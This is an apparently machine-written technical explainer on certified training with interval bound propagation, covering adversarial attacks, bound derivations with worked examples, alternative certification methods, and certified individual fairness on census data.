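# Certified Training for Fairness, Uncertainty and Stable Explanations

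## How interval bound propagation trains a network with a guarantee

Certified training methods compute a provable bound on a neural network's worst behaviour over a set of inputs and adjust the weights to improve that bound. The trained network comes with certificates, which are proofs that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Researchers first built these methods for image classifiers, to ensure that no small change to the pixels could alter the predicted class. The same methods are now also used to limit how differently a network treats similar people, how confident it can be on inputs unlike its training data, how badly its confidence can be miscalibrated, and how far its explanations can shift.

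Much of this work uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer, up to the output. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed that this rather crude technique could train larger networks than more refined techniques could. According to the related-work survey in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), IBP still underlies most certified training.

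### Attacks and certificates

An image classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that deep networks that do well on ordinary test images misclassify altered images that look the same to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of how this can happen. Suppose that each of n pixels may change by at most r, the perturbation radius, and that the weights of a linear unit have average size m. Changing every pixel by r, with the same sign as its weight, shifts the unit's output by r·m·n. For a given r and m, this shift grows with the number of pixels.

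Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. At r = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random changes are a poor substitute for deliberate ones because their effects on a linear unit mostly cancel. A network they trained on images with random noise of size r in every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the deliberately altered images.

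Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence into an optimisation problem. Around each training input x lies a box of allowed inputs, all those whose coordinates each differ from x by at most r. Training should minimise the largest loss anywhere in the box. Finding that largest loss is hard, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack. PGD starts at a random point in the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It then moves every coordinate by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats:

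x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Adversarial training feeds the inputs that PGD finds back into the training data.

PGD can miss the worst input. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Gowal and colleagues found such a case in a small convolutional network. At r = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found only variants of a handwritten "eight" that the network still classified as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box found a variant that the network classified as a "two".

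An attack therefore gives one-sided information. The input it finds is a real member of the box, so the true worst case is at least that bad, and it may be worse. A certificate works from the opposite side. It proves a limit that no input in the box exceeds, and the true worst case may be milder than the limit. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation as a chain of inequalities:

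attacked loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

For accuracy, the order is reversed. If a network has 60% accuracy under attack and 50% certified accuracy, its real worst-case accuracy is between 50% and 60%.

A sound verification method never certifies a property that fails somewhere in the set. A complete method certifies every property that holds, given enough time. Achieving both takes a lot of computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, and that in practice hard cases often exceed any reasonable computing budget. IBP is sound but not complete, so a property may still hold when an IBP check fails.

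### Carrying a box through the layers

The box at each layer has a centre μ and half-widths ρ, so coordinate j lies between μⱼ − ρⱼ and μⱼ + ρⱼ. At the input, μ is the image and every ρⱼ equals r.

An affine layer computes Wx + b. Write each coordinate as xⱼ = μⱼ + tⱼ, where tⱼ is at most ρⱼ in size. Output i is then (Wμ + b)ᵢ plus the sum of Wᵢⱼtⱼ over all j. This sum is largest when every tⱼ takes its full size and the sign of Wᵢⱼ, and its value there is the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|ρⱼ. The smallest value is the same number with a minus sign. So the layer turns the box into a new one with

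new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|ρ,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. In the first layer the half-width is |W|r, with r standing for a vector that repeats the radius. This is the shift that Goodfellow and colleagues computed for a linear unit. For a purely linear classifier with two classes, the attack and the interval bound give the same answer, and both are exact.

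The interval then goes through the activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the lowest and highest possible outputs. Sigmoid and tanh work the same way. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show where IBP loses precision. Take

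f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the point (1, 0.9), where f = 1.8, with r = 0.1. Then x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.8, 1.0]. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.9 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives [1.7, 2.1]. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.1 and the same half-width, which gives [−0.1, 0.3]. ReLU leaves the sum's interval alone and cuts the difference's interval to [0, 0.3]. The output is the sum neuron minus the difference neuron, so its lower limit is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 and its upper limit is 2.1 − 0 = 2.1. IBP returns [1.4, 2.1].

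The true range is narrower, at [1.6, 2.0]. Where x₁ is at least x₂, both neurons are active and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Where x₁ is smaller than x₂, the difference neuron outputs zero and f = x₁ + x₂. Over the box, f has a minimum of 1.6 when x₂ = 0.8 and a maximum of 2.0 when x₂ = 1.0 and x₁ is at least 1.0.

The slack arises because IBP computes a separate interval for each neuron and does not track that both neurons depend on the same inputs. For f to reach the lower limit of 1.4, the sum neuron would have to output 1.7, which requires x₁ = 0.9, while the difference neuron would have to output 0.3, which requires x₁ = 1.1. No input satisfies both conditions. The upper limit is also unreachable, since a sum of 2.1 requires x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 1.0, where the difference neuron outputs 0.1 and not 0. This problem does not arise with one hidden neuron. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev,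 2024) uses the example 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], for which IBP gives the exact interval, [0, 2].

In the two-neuron network, the gradient of f at (1, 0.9) is (0, 2), so an attacker who wants a low output reduces x₂ by 0.1 and reaches the true minimum, 1.6. Suppose a rule requires f to stay above 1.5. The rule holds everywhere in the box, and the attack finds no violation. IBP cannot prove the rule, though it can prove that f stays above 1.3.

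### Turning the bound into a loss

A certificate for a classifier must prove that the true class keeps the highest logit throughout the box. Gowal and colleagues construct worst-case logits ẑ, in which the true class takes its lower bound and every other class takes its upper bound. If the true class still has the highest logit in ẑ, the prediction is certified.

The certified loss is the cross-entropy evaluated at the same ẑ. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, equals ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_true)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It rises when a wrong logit rises or the true logit falls, so its value at ẑ is at least as large as its value at any input in the box. A certified loss below ln 2, about 0.69, proves that the prediction cannot change within the box, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1 and every wrong logit lies below the true one.

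Training minimises a weighted mixture of ordinary and certified loss:

L = κ · ℓ(z) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ)

In an example with two classes, the true class has an ordinary logit of 2 and a worst-case logit of 0.5, while the other class has an ordinary logit of 0 and a worst-case logit of 1.0. The ordinary loss is 0.13 and the certified loss is 0.97, so at κ = 1/2 the mixture is 0.55. Ordinary training would have little left to improve on this example, but training on the mixture still pushes the weights towards a narrower output box or a wider margin. Gradients flow through the bounds as they do through the network, because the bounds are built from sums, absolute values and ReLUs. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses the same property to add interval bounds to a loss for networks that stand in for other models inside optimisation problems.

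Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound a little by merging the last linear layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose the true class has logit h₁ + h₂ and its rival has logit h₁, with h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0.2, 0.4]. Bounding the logits separately gives a lower bound of 0.2 for the true class and an upper bound of 1 for the rival, so the check fails. Subtracting the logits before bounding cancels h₁ and leaves a margin of h₂, which is at least 0.2, so the check succeeds.

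The certified loss has to be introduced gradually, because early in training the output boxes are so wide that it gives little useful direction. Gowal and colleagues begin with κ = 1 and r = 0, which is ordinary training, then lower κ to 1/2 and slowly raise r to its target. The gradual increase of r matters more than the change in κ, and they found it necessary. The target can exceed the radius of interest. For example, their best certificates on MNIST at r = 0.1 came from a network trained at r = 0.2.

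Training is sensitive to the schedule for raising r. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, raised r on MNIST 2.5 times faster than the original schedule, and training failed to converge. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they kept the original schedule with a target of 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps. The ordinary error fell quickly to about 20%, but the certified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 passes through the data. Adding the squared widths of all the intermediate boxes to the loss made progress steadier. Later work shortened the schedule further, mainly through different starting weights and extra normalisation layers.

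### Why ordinary networks get empty certificates

IBP can be applied to any network after training, but it usually proves nothing about a network trained without the bound. Such networks are hard to verify even with much stronger methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained the same architecture with PGD and with IBP, then tested both networks with a verifier that combines relaxed bounds with exact search.

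| Data and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, r = 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST, r = 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| MNIST, r = 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, r = 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

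The "about 0%" figure is based on only ten images. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten, so the researchers stopped there. Even if it could certify 25% of all images, it would fail on ten in a row about once in eighteen tries. On MNIST at r = 0.1, the best attack in the study still left 98.97% of the PGD-trained networks' predictions correct. Most of those predictions may well be safe throughout the box, although the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

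In an ordinary network, many positive and negative contributions from one layer cancel in the next, so the real output moves little. IBP takes the absolute values of the weights at every layer, so it adds up contributions that would have cancelled. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect with tightness, the half-width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the half-width of the IBP box. In the two-neuron network, if the radius is small enough to keep both neurons active, f is 2x₂. Its true half-width is 2r, while IBP gives 4r, so the tightness is 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a four-layer network had a tightness of 0.001 after PGD training, so its IBP box was about a thousand times too wide. After IBP training, the same architecture reached 0.803, but its clean accuracy was 63.0%, against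 81.2% with PGD.

So training changes the network until the crude bound fits it. Different weights can compute the same function and still get different bounds. In the box around (1, 0.9), the network ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) has the same output as the two-neuron network above. IBP bounds its first term by [1.6, 2.0] and its second by [0, 0.1], which gives an output bound of [1.5, 2.0], compared with [1.4, 2.1] for the earlier network. The true range for both is [1.6, 2.0].

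Real networks also adapt in this way. Gowal and colleagues compared the certified error of their trained networks under IBP alone and under an exact solver. On MNIST at r = 0.3, IBP gave 8.21% and the solver 8.05%. The gap was larger on MNIST at r = 0.1, 2.92% against 2.23%, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 55.88% against 49.98%. The CIFAR-10 gap shows that an easily computed bound can still understate a network's robustness, even when the network was trained against it. Newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP mix IBP with attacks during training to recover some clean accuracy, then use a sound verifier for the proof.

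### The general recipe

Little in the derivation depends on images or class labels. The method is to choose a set of inputs, choose the quantity that must stay within limits, find a sound bound on that quantity over the whole set, and add the bound to the training loss. The set can also consist of weights instead of inputs. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) puts intervals around the network's weights and propagates them to get a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy for every version of the model within those intervals. This requires a more general multiplication rule, because each product involves two intervals, whereas ordinary IBP multiplies one interval by a fixed weight.

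Individual fairness requires that people who count as similar get similar outputs. Here the set is everyone within a fair distance δ of a given person, and the quantity is the difference in output, which must not exceed ε.

For uncertainty, the set is a box around an out-of-distribution input (one that belongs to none of the training classes), and the quantity is the network's confidence, its largest class probability. A related problem is calibration, or how closely the network's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Here the sets are boxes around test inputs, and the quantity is the calibration error.

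For explanations, the set is again often a box around the input, and the quantity is the change in the input gradient. This gradient is the derivative of the output or loss with respect to each feature, and many tools display it as an explanation.

The certificate covers only the inputs in the chosen set. A certified accuracy of 93.80% on MNIST means the proof succeeded for 93.80% of the test images, each with its own box of radius 0.3. A new image needs a new check, and a rotated digit will generally lie outside the box around the original image.

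### Other sources of certificates

IBP needs the least computation of several methods that give a sound bound. The most closely related method, linear relaxation, replaces IBP's two numbers per neuron with two linear functions of the input, one below the neuron's value and one above it, which preserves some of the shared dependence. In the two-neuron network, the difference d = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3], and over that interval ReLU(d) is at most 0.75(d + 0.1) and at least d. Inserting the upper line gives f ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075, which is at least 1.55 over the box. Inserting the lower line gives f ≤ 2x₂, which is at most 2.0. The resulting interval, [1.55, 2.0], proves the rule that f stays above 1.5, which IBP failed to prove. *Position* (2025) describes IBP as more general and relaxation as usually tighter. Tighter bounds do not always train better networks. In the CTBENCH comparison,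 CROWN-IBP, a hybrid of relaxation and IBP, reached a certified accuracy of 57.11% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, slightly above IBP's 55.99%, but at 8/255 it reached only 32.59% against IBP's 35.28%. One explanation researchers offer is that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise.

Randomised smoothing replaces the network's single prediction with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. The usual reference is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the winning class has probability p above one half under the noise, the vote cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.32. The distance is Euclidean, the square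 root of the summed squared changes, so it is not directly comparable with the radius of a box. Because p has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) use 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on p, with a failure probability of 0.001. The classifier abstains when that limit falls below one half. The method uses only the network's outputs, which helps it scale, but each prediction takes thousands of runs. A recent noise-based network in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) has a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 on ImageNet, a large image collection.

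If a network has Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most K·r. Each layer has such a constant, and their product is a valid constant for the whole network. In the two-neuron example, with distance measured by the largest coordinate change, each affine layer has constant 2 and ReLU has constant 1. The product is 4, which gives 1.8 ± 0.4, or [1.4, 2.2]. The network's smallest valid constant is 2, which would give the exact range. Lipschitz-based training therefore tries to keep the computed constant small while preserving a wide margin between the classes. As with IBP, training with a slightly larger radius helps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) trains its models for handwritten letters at radius 0.4 for certificates at 0.3. The paper mainly addresses the gap between proofs that assume exact real numbers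 and computers that round. A certificate usually covers the network as computed in exact arithmetic, and extending it to the program that runs takes a separate argument.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives exact answers for ReLU networks. It assigns an on/off variable to each ReLU whose input sign is uncertain, and for each setting of these variables the network is linear. The two-neuron example needs one variable, because the sum neuron is always active. With the difference neuron on, f = 2x₂ ranges over [1.6, 2.0]. With it off, f = x₁ + x₂ ranges over [1.8, 2.0]. The true range is therefore [1.6, 2.0]. Each additional uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, which is why the method slows down badly on large networks. Gowal and colleagues checked their trained models with the formulation from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017),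 with a limit of ten minutes per image. When time ran out, they solved a relaxed version of the problem, and if that also failed, they counted the image as open to attack, so the certified figure stayed sound.

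## Similar treatment of similar people, certified by intervals

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness, the similar treatment of similar people, in 2012 as an alternative to group fairness. Group fairness compares averages, such as the share of men and the share of women who get a loan. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, object that a model can meet a group criterion and still treat particular users in plainly unfair ways.

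Interval bounds fit most directly with a local version of the requirement, which concerns one person at a time. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) use this version in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*. A network f is locally fair at a person x if

d(x, x″) ≤ δ implies |f(x) − f(x″)| ≤ ε, for every x″.

Here d is the fair distance, δ the similarity threshold and ε the tolerated difference in output. The violation at x is the smallest ε for which the condition holds. A violation of 0 means that everyone within δ of x gets the same output as x. The comparison covers every combination of features within that distance, whether or not a real person has it.

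### Who counts as similar

Wicker and colleagues measure similarity with a Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)),

where S is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per feature. If S is the identity matrix, d is ordinary Euclidean distance. In general, the people within δ of x fill an ellipse, or its counterpart in more dimensions. A large diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ means that similar people may differ a lot in feature i. A positive off-diagonal entry means that two features can rise or fall together at little cost in distance.

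An analyst can write such a metric by hand. The simplest choice gives gender no weight, so two people who differ only in gender are at distance 0. But other features can still indicate gender. For example, Adult, a standard data set for predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, lists some people as "husband" and others as "wife".

Yurochkin and colleagues learn these traces from data. They fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other features, and its weights give a direction in feature space along which men and women tend to differ. This direction and the gender and race coordinates span what they call the sensitive subspace. Their metric excludes differences within this subspace and measures the remaining differences by ordinary distance.

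Their training method, SenSR, then works much like adversarial training. For each training example, it uses a gradient search to look for a comparable person on whom the model does badly, by maximising the loss minus λ times the squared fair distance. The penalty weight λ goes up when the average movement exceeds a set budget and down when it falls below that budget. SenSR then updates the model's weights on the people the search found.

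Yurochkin and colleagues tested the result on Adult by making two copies of each person, one a husband and one a wife, and counting how often both got the same classification. The share rose from 84.8% with ordinary training to 93.4% with SenSR. With four copies that differed in gender and race, it rose from 86.5% to 98.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. The husband and wife result is more informative because the sensitive subspace did not directly include those two features. These results are not certificates in the sense used here, because a gradient search can miss the worst case.

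### The link to adversarial robustness

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, observe that an adversarial example breaches individual fairness, because a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Robustness and individual fairness differ mainly in the shape of the input set. An image classifier has to be stable in a box with the same radius for every pixel, while a fair model has to be stable in a region that is long in the sensitive directions and short in the others. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, give both a single definition, which requires close inputs to have close outputs. The fairness-testing paper *fAux* (2022) adds that robustness tests look for weakness against anomalous inputs, while fairness tests look for sensitivity to protected attributes.

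Yeom and Fredrikson applied randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over random noise, to fairness. For a yes-or-no classifier and a weighted Euclidean metric with weight wᵢ on feature i, they add Gaussian noise with variance 1/(2πwᵢ) to that feature. For any original network, the smoothed probabilities of two people then differ by at most their distance under this metric. This bound is the same for all inputs, unlike the radius that smoothing certifies in image classification, which varies from one input to the next.

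Estimating the average from 100,000 noisy copies per person loosens the bound for a given pair by 0.01, and the bound can fail with a probability of at most 0.00018. In detecting epileptic seizures from recordings of brain activity, the unsmoothed network was 96.6% accurate and a logistic regression 82.2%. Gaussian smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three kinds of metric tested. On the other three data sets, the unsmoothed network was within 1.5% of the logistic regression, so it had less of an advantage to preserve.

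The guarantee covers the probability but not the decision based on it. Two applicants with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost equal by this measure, but a cut-off at 0.5 rejects one and accepts the other. The interval certificates below have the same limitation because they also bound differences in probability.

### Fitting a box around the ellipse

IBP takes a box as input, but the people similar to x fill an ellipse. Wicker and colleagues prove that everyone within fair distance δ of x lies in the box around x whose half-width for feature i is δ√Sᵢᵢ, so IBP can use that box.

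To see why, let R be the symmetric square root of S, so that RR = S. Every permitted displacement from x can be written as Ru, where u is a vector of length at most δ. Coordinate i of the displacement is the dot product of row i of R and u. Its maximum is δ times the row's length, reached when u has length δ and points along the row. The row's squared length is Sᵢᵢ, so the maximum is δ√Sᵢᵢ.

Take two features with

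S = [[4, 1.5], [1.5, 1]] and δ = 0.1.

The box's half-widths are 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 and 0.1 × √1 = 0.1. It is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the ellipse, but its corners lie outside the ellipse. The corner at (0.2, −0.1) is at a fair distance of √(0.14/1.75), or about 0.28, nearly three times the limit. The distance is large because the two features tend to move together in this metric, but at that corner they move in opposite directions. A certificate for the box therefore also covers people who do not count as similar.

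The proof remains valid, but the bound becomes looser. The linear score x₁ − 2x₂ differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.14 among the people who count as similar, but by 0.4 at the corner just mentioned. For the score x₁ + 2x₂, the corresponding numbers are 0.37 and 0.40, so the box loosens the bound only slightly when the output depends on the features in the direction in which they vary together.

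Wicker and colleagues run IBP on this box and use the width of the output interval as their bound on the violation. The bound is sound because the box contains the person at the centre and all the similar people. It is also loose, because it covers any two people in the box, while the definition only compares neighbours with the centre. For the score x₁ − 2x₂, the interval is 0.8 wide, but the true violation is 0.14.

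A classifier outputs probabilities, so one more step is needed to turn intervals of logits into intervals of probabilities. The lowest probability of a class is computed from its lowest logit and the highest logits of all the other classes, and its highest probability from its highest logit and the lowest logits of the others. If one class has a logit in [0.9, 1.1] and its only rival has one in [−0.1, 0.1], the first class has a probability between 0.69 and 0.77, and the certified violation is 0.08. The calculation takes little enough compute for a lender to run it alongside every decision.

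The ellipse fills 52% of the box in the two-feature example. With ten uncorrelated features it would fill only 0.25%, and correlations make the share even smaller. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the share shrinks faster than exponentially and that the constraint could become too strict for data with many features.

They also compute a lower bound on the violation by running PGD inside the box. This bound is valid for the box but not for the fairness definition. In the linear example, PGD would find the corner and return 0.4, well above the true violation of 0.14. Confining the search to the ellipse would give a valid bound.

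The metric in the experiments poses a more serious problem. The paper's appendix sets S to the matrix that removes the sensitive directions and then uses S⁻¹ in the distance, but such a matrix has no inverse. SenSR uses the same matrix in place of S⁻¹. Under its metric, two people can lie arbitrarily far apart in a sensitive direction and still count as similar, so no finite box contains everyone similar to a given person. Using the matrix as S in the formula δ√Sᵢᵢ instead makes the box narrowest in the features that matter most for fairness, and a feature that coincides with a sensitive direction cannot vary at all.

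Adding a small number η to the diagonal of SenSR's matrix before inverting it would repair this by making S finite. The half-width would then be δ/√η for a feature that coincides with a sensitive direction. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, such a feature could move by 0.5 and an unrelated one by about 0.05. The appendix does not discuss the point, so it is unclear how closely the boxes in the experiments match the intended notion of similarity.

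### From one person to a population

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, note that certified training for fairness often yields only local guarantees, because large radii rarely work in practice. Each new applicant therefore needs a new certificate. A guarantee for every possible input would remove this need, but the existing methods rely on mixed-integer programming and can handle networks of only a few dozen neurons. Wicker and colleagues add that such a guarantee also constrains the network on absurd inputs, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small-business loan.

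Gupta and colleagues suggest monitoring the model after deployment. Their monitor stores past decisions and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. It handles networks with more than 350 million parameters because it uses only their inputs and outputs. Robust training reduced the number of alarms considerably, but models trained with leading methods still produced many. The monitor can detect a violation only after both people have received their decisions.

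A guarantee about a population falls between local and universal guarantees. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, found that perfect fairness on a training sample does not carry over to the population it came from, but a weaker requirement does: a random pair of similar people gets similar treatment with high probability.

Wicker and colleagues also guarantee fairness only on average, but their guarantee holds for a whole family of populations. They measure the distance between two populations with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. A network is distributionally fair if the average local violation stays below ε for every population within distance γ of the observed one.

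With n observed people, finding the worst case is an optimisation problem in which an adversary moves each person xᵢ by a vector φᵢ. The adversary tries to make the average violation as large as possible while keeping the average length of the moves within γ. With 1,000 people and γ = 0.1, it can move everyone by 0.1, or move 100 people by 1 and leave the others alone. The guarantee covers only the average violation, so a few people can have large violations even when ε is small.

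SenSR also uses a Wasserstein distance, but it measures the moves in fair distance, so it changes people only into others who count as comparable. Wicker and colleagues use γ to describe how the population may change and δ to describe who counts as similar within it.

Gradient ascent on the moves gives a lower limit on the worst case, subject to the caveat about PGD above. For the upper limit, Wicker and colleagues replace the search over moves with a radius tᵢ for each person and enlarge that person's similarity threshold from δ to δ + tᵢ. The enlarged box is meant to contain the person after any move of length tᵢ, along with everyone similar to the moved person. They then choose the radii, with an average of at most γ, that make the average IBP bound as large as possible.

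### Does the upper bound hold?

The appendix proves that the maximum of this last problem is a valid upper bound. Any other choice of radii may give a value below the true worst case, so the search has to find the global maximum, but the argument that it does is incomplete.

Each person's bound grows with the radius. The appendix notes that a growing function of one variable is quasi-convex, a property that rules out certain kinds of local optimum, and cites a convergence theorem for quasi-convex functions. But the quantity to maximise is a sum over people, and a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. Maximisation also needs the mirror-image property, quasi-concavity, under which the value halfway between two points is at least the smaller of the values at those points.

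The search can fail with only two people. Suppose each person has a bound of 0.1 at radius 0, 0.2 at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 2, and the average radius may be at most 1. If both people get radius 1, the average bound is 0.2. If one gets radius 2 and the other gets radius 0, the average bound is 0.5, whichever person gets radius 2. The equal split lies halfway between these two better solutions, and a search that stopped there would report 0.2 as an upper bound when the maximum is at least 0.5.

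Wicker and colleagues compared their search with a search over a grid of 500 radii for each of 50 people. In six of fifteen combinations of data set and training method, their search gave a lower value than the grid, by up to 0.033. They consider this tolerable because the values average about 0.3. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a certificate must never be below the true maximum. In the other nine combinations, their search gave a higher value than the grid, once by 0.113. No permitted choice of radii can give a value above the true maximum, so either the grid was too coarse or the search exceeded its budget.

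The duality that Yurochkin and colleagues use for SenSR would give a safer bound. Write B(xᵢ, t) for the IBP bound of person i at enlarged radius δ + t. Then for any price λ ≥ 0,

λγ + (1/n) Σ maxₜ [B(xᵢ, t) − λt]

is at least as large as the maximum. A poor choice of λ makes this figure looser but never invalid. If only the three radii above are allowed, λ = 0.4 gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is exactly right.

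The same formula also deals with a gap in the appendix's main proof, which assumes that each observed person moves as a whole. A population within the Wasserstein ball may also split one person's share. With one observed person and the bounds above, moving the whole share by 1 gives 0.2, but moving half of it by 2 gives 0.5. A second proof is meant to cover splitting, but it gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance where a lower bound is needed.

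The sum δ + tᵢ also mixes units, because the threshold δ is a fair distance and tᵢ is the ordinary length of a move. Suppose Sᵢᵢ = 0.25, δ = 0.05 and tᵢ = 0.1. The enlarged half-width is then 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so a person who moves by 0.1 in that feature leaves the box. This can happen whenever a diagonal entry of S is below 1, and the matrix in the appendix has no diagonal entries above 1. Half-widths of δ√Sᵢᵢ + tᵢ would cover the moved person and the people similar to them.

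The observed people are only a sample, so Wicker and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. It guarantees that the sample average is within τ of the population average with probability at least 1 − λ (here λ is the failure probability) if the sample size n is at least ln(2/λ)/(2τ²). For 1,000 people and a probability of 95%, τ is 0.043. The inequality applies to averages of independent terms, so it suits the local bounds. The distributional bound needs a further argument because all the people share one budget. Yurochkin and colleagues give an argument of this kind for SenSR.

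The published distributional figures are therefore best read as estimates of an upper bound. The local figures do not depend on the search over radii.

### Training on census data

Wicker and colleagues turn their bounds into three training losses, each the ordinary loss plus α times a fairness penalty:

- F-IBP penalises the average local IBP bound.
- L-DIF penalises the lower bound on the distributional violation, which comes from gradient ascent.
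- U-DIF penalises the upper bound on the distributional violation.

Training with F-IBP took less than five minutes on a laptop for networks with more than 4,000 neurons, whereas mixed-integer training had taken up to ten hours for networks with 64.

The main experiments use Folktables, a collection of data sets drawn from US census surveys between 2015 and 2021. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Income), has a job (Employ) or has health insurance (Coverage). Gender is the protected attribute. The networks have two layers of 256 neurons, and the bounds use 1,000 people from the test set, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1.

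As a baseline, the researchers removed the gender feature. This gave the best accuracy, at 0.820 on Income, 0.809 on Employ and 0.721 on Coverage. The distributional bounds were 1.000, 0.999 and 1.000, which guarantee almost nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Local bound | Distributional bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | SenSR | 0.782 | 0.895 | 0.995 |
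| Income | F-IBP | 0.771 | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Income | U-DIF | 0.725 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Employ | SenSR | 0.743 | 0.247 | 0.639 |
| Employ | F-IBP | 0.743 | 0.040 | 0.178 |
| Employ | U-DIF | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| Coverage | SenSR | 0.709 | 0.538 | 0.899 |
| Coverage | F-IBP | 0.699 | 0.162 | 0.288 |
| Coverage | U-DIF | 0.681 | 0.000 | 0.071 |

On Income, F-IBP cuts the local bound from SenSR's 0.895 to 0.076, with accuracy about one percentage point lower. Some of the drop in the bound reflects fairer treatment, and some reflects a network that is easier to bound, because SenSR, like PGD training, tends to leave a network about which IBP can prove little. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, so the drop doesn't mean that F-IBP made the network twelve times fairer.

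U-DIF brings the local bound close to zero, but on Income it loses 9.5 points of accuracy compared with removing gender. A network with constant output would have a local bound of exactly zero, so the low bounds have to be read together with the accuracy.

L-DIF falls between F-IBP and U-DIF. It reached an accuracy of 0.738 and a local bound of 0.025 on Employ, and 0.698 and 0.101 on Coverage. Oddly, L-DIF beats F-IBP on an IBP bound even though its penalty is based on gradient search. This may be because L-DIF penalises differences in output directly, while SenSR penalises only the loss, but the paper does not examine this.

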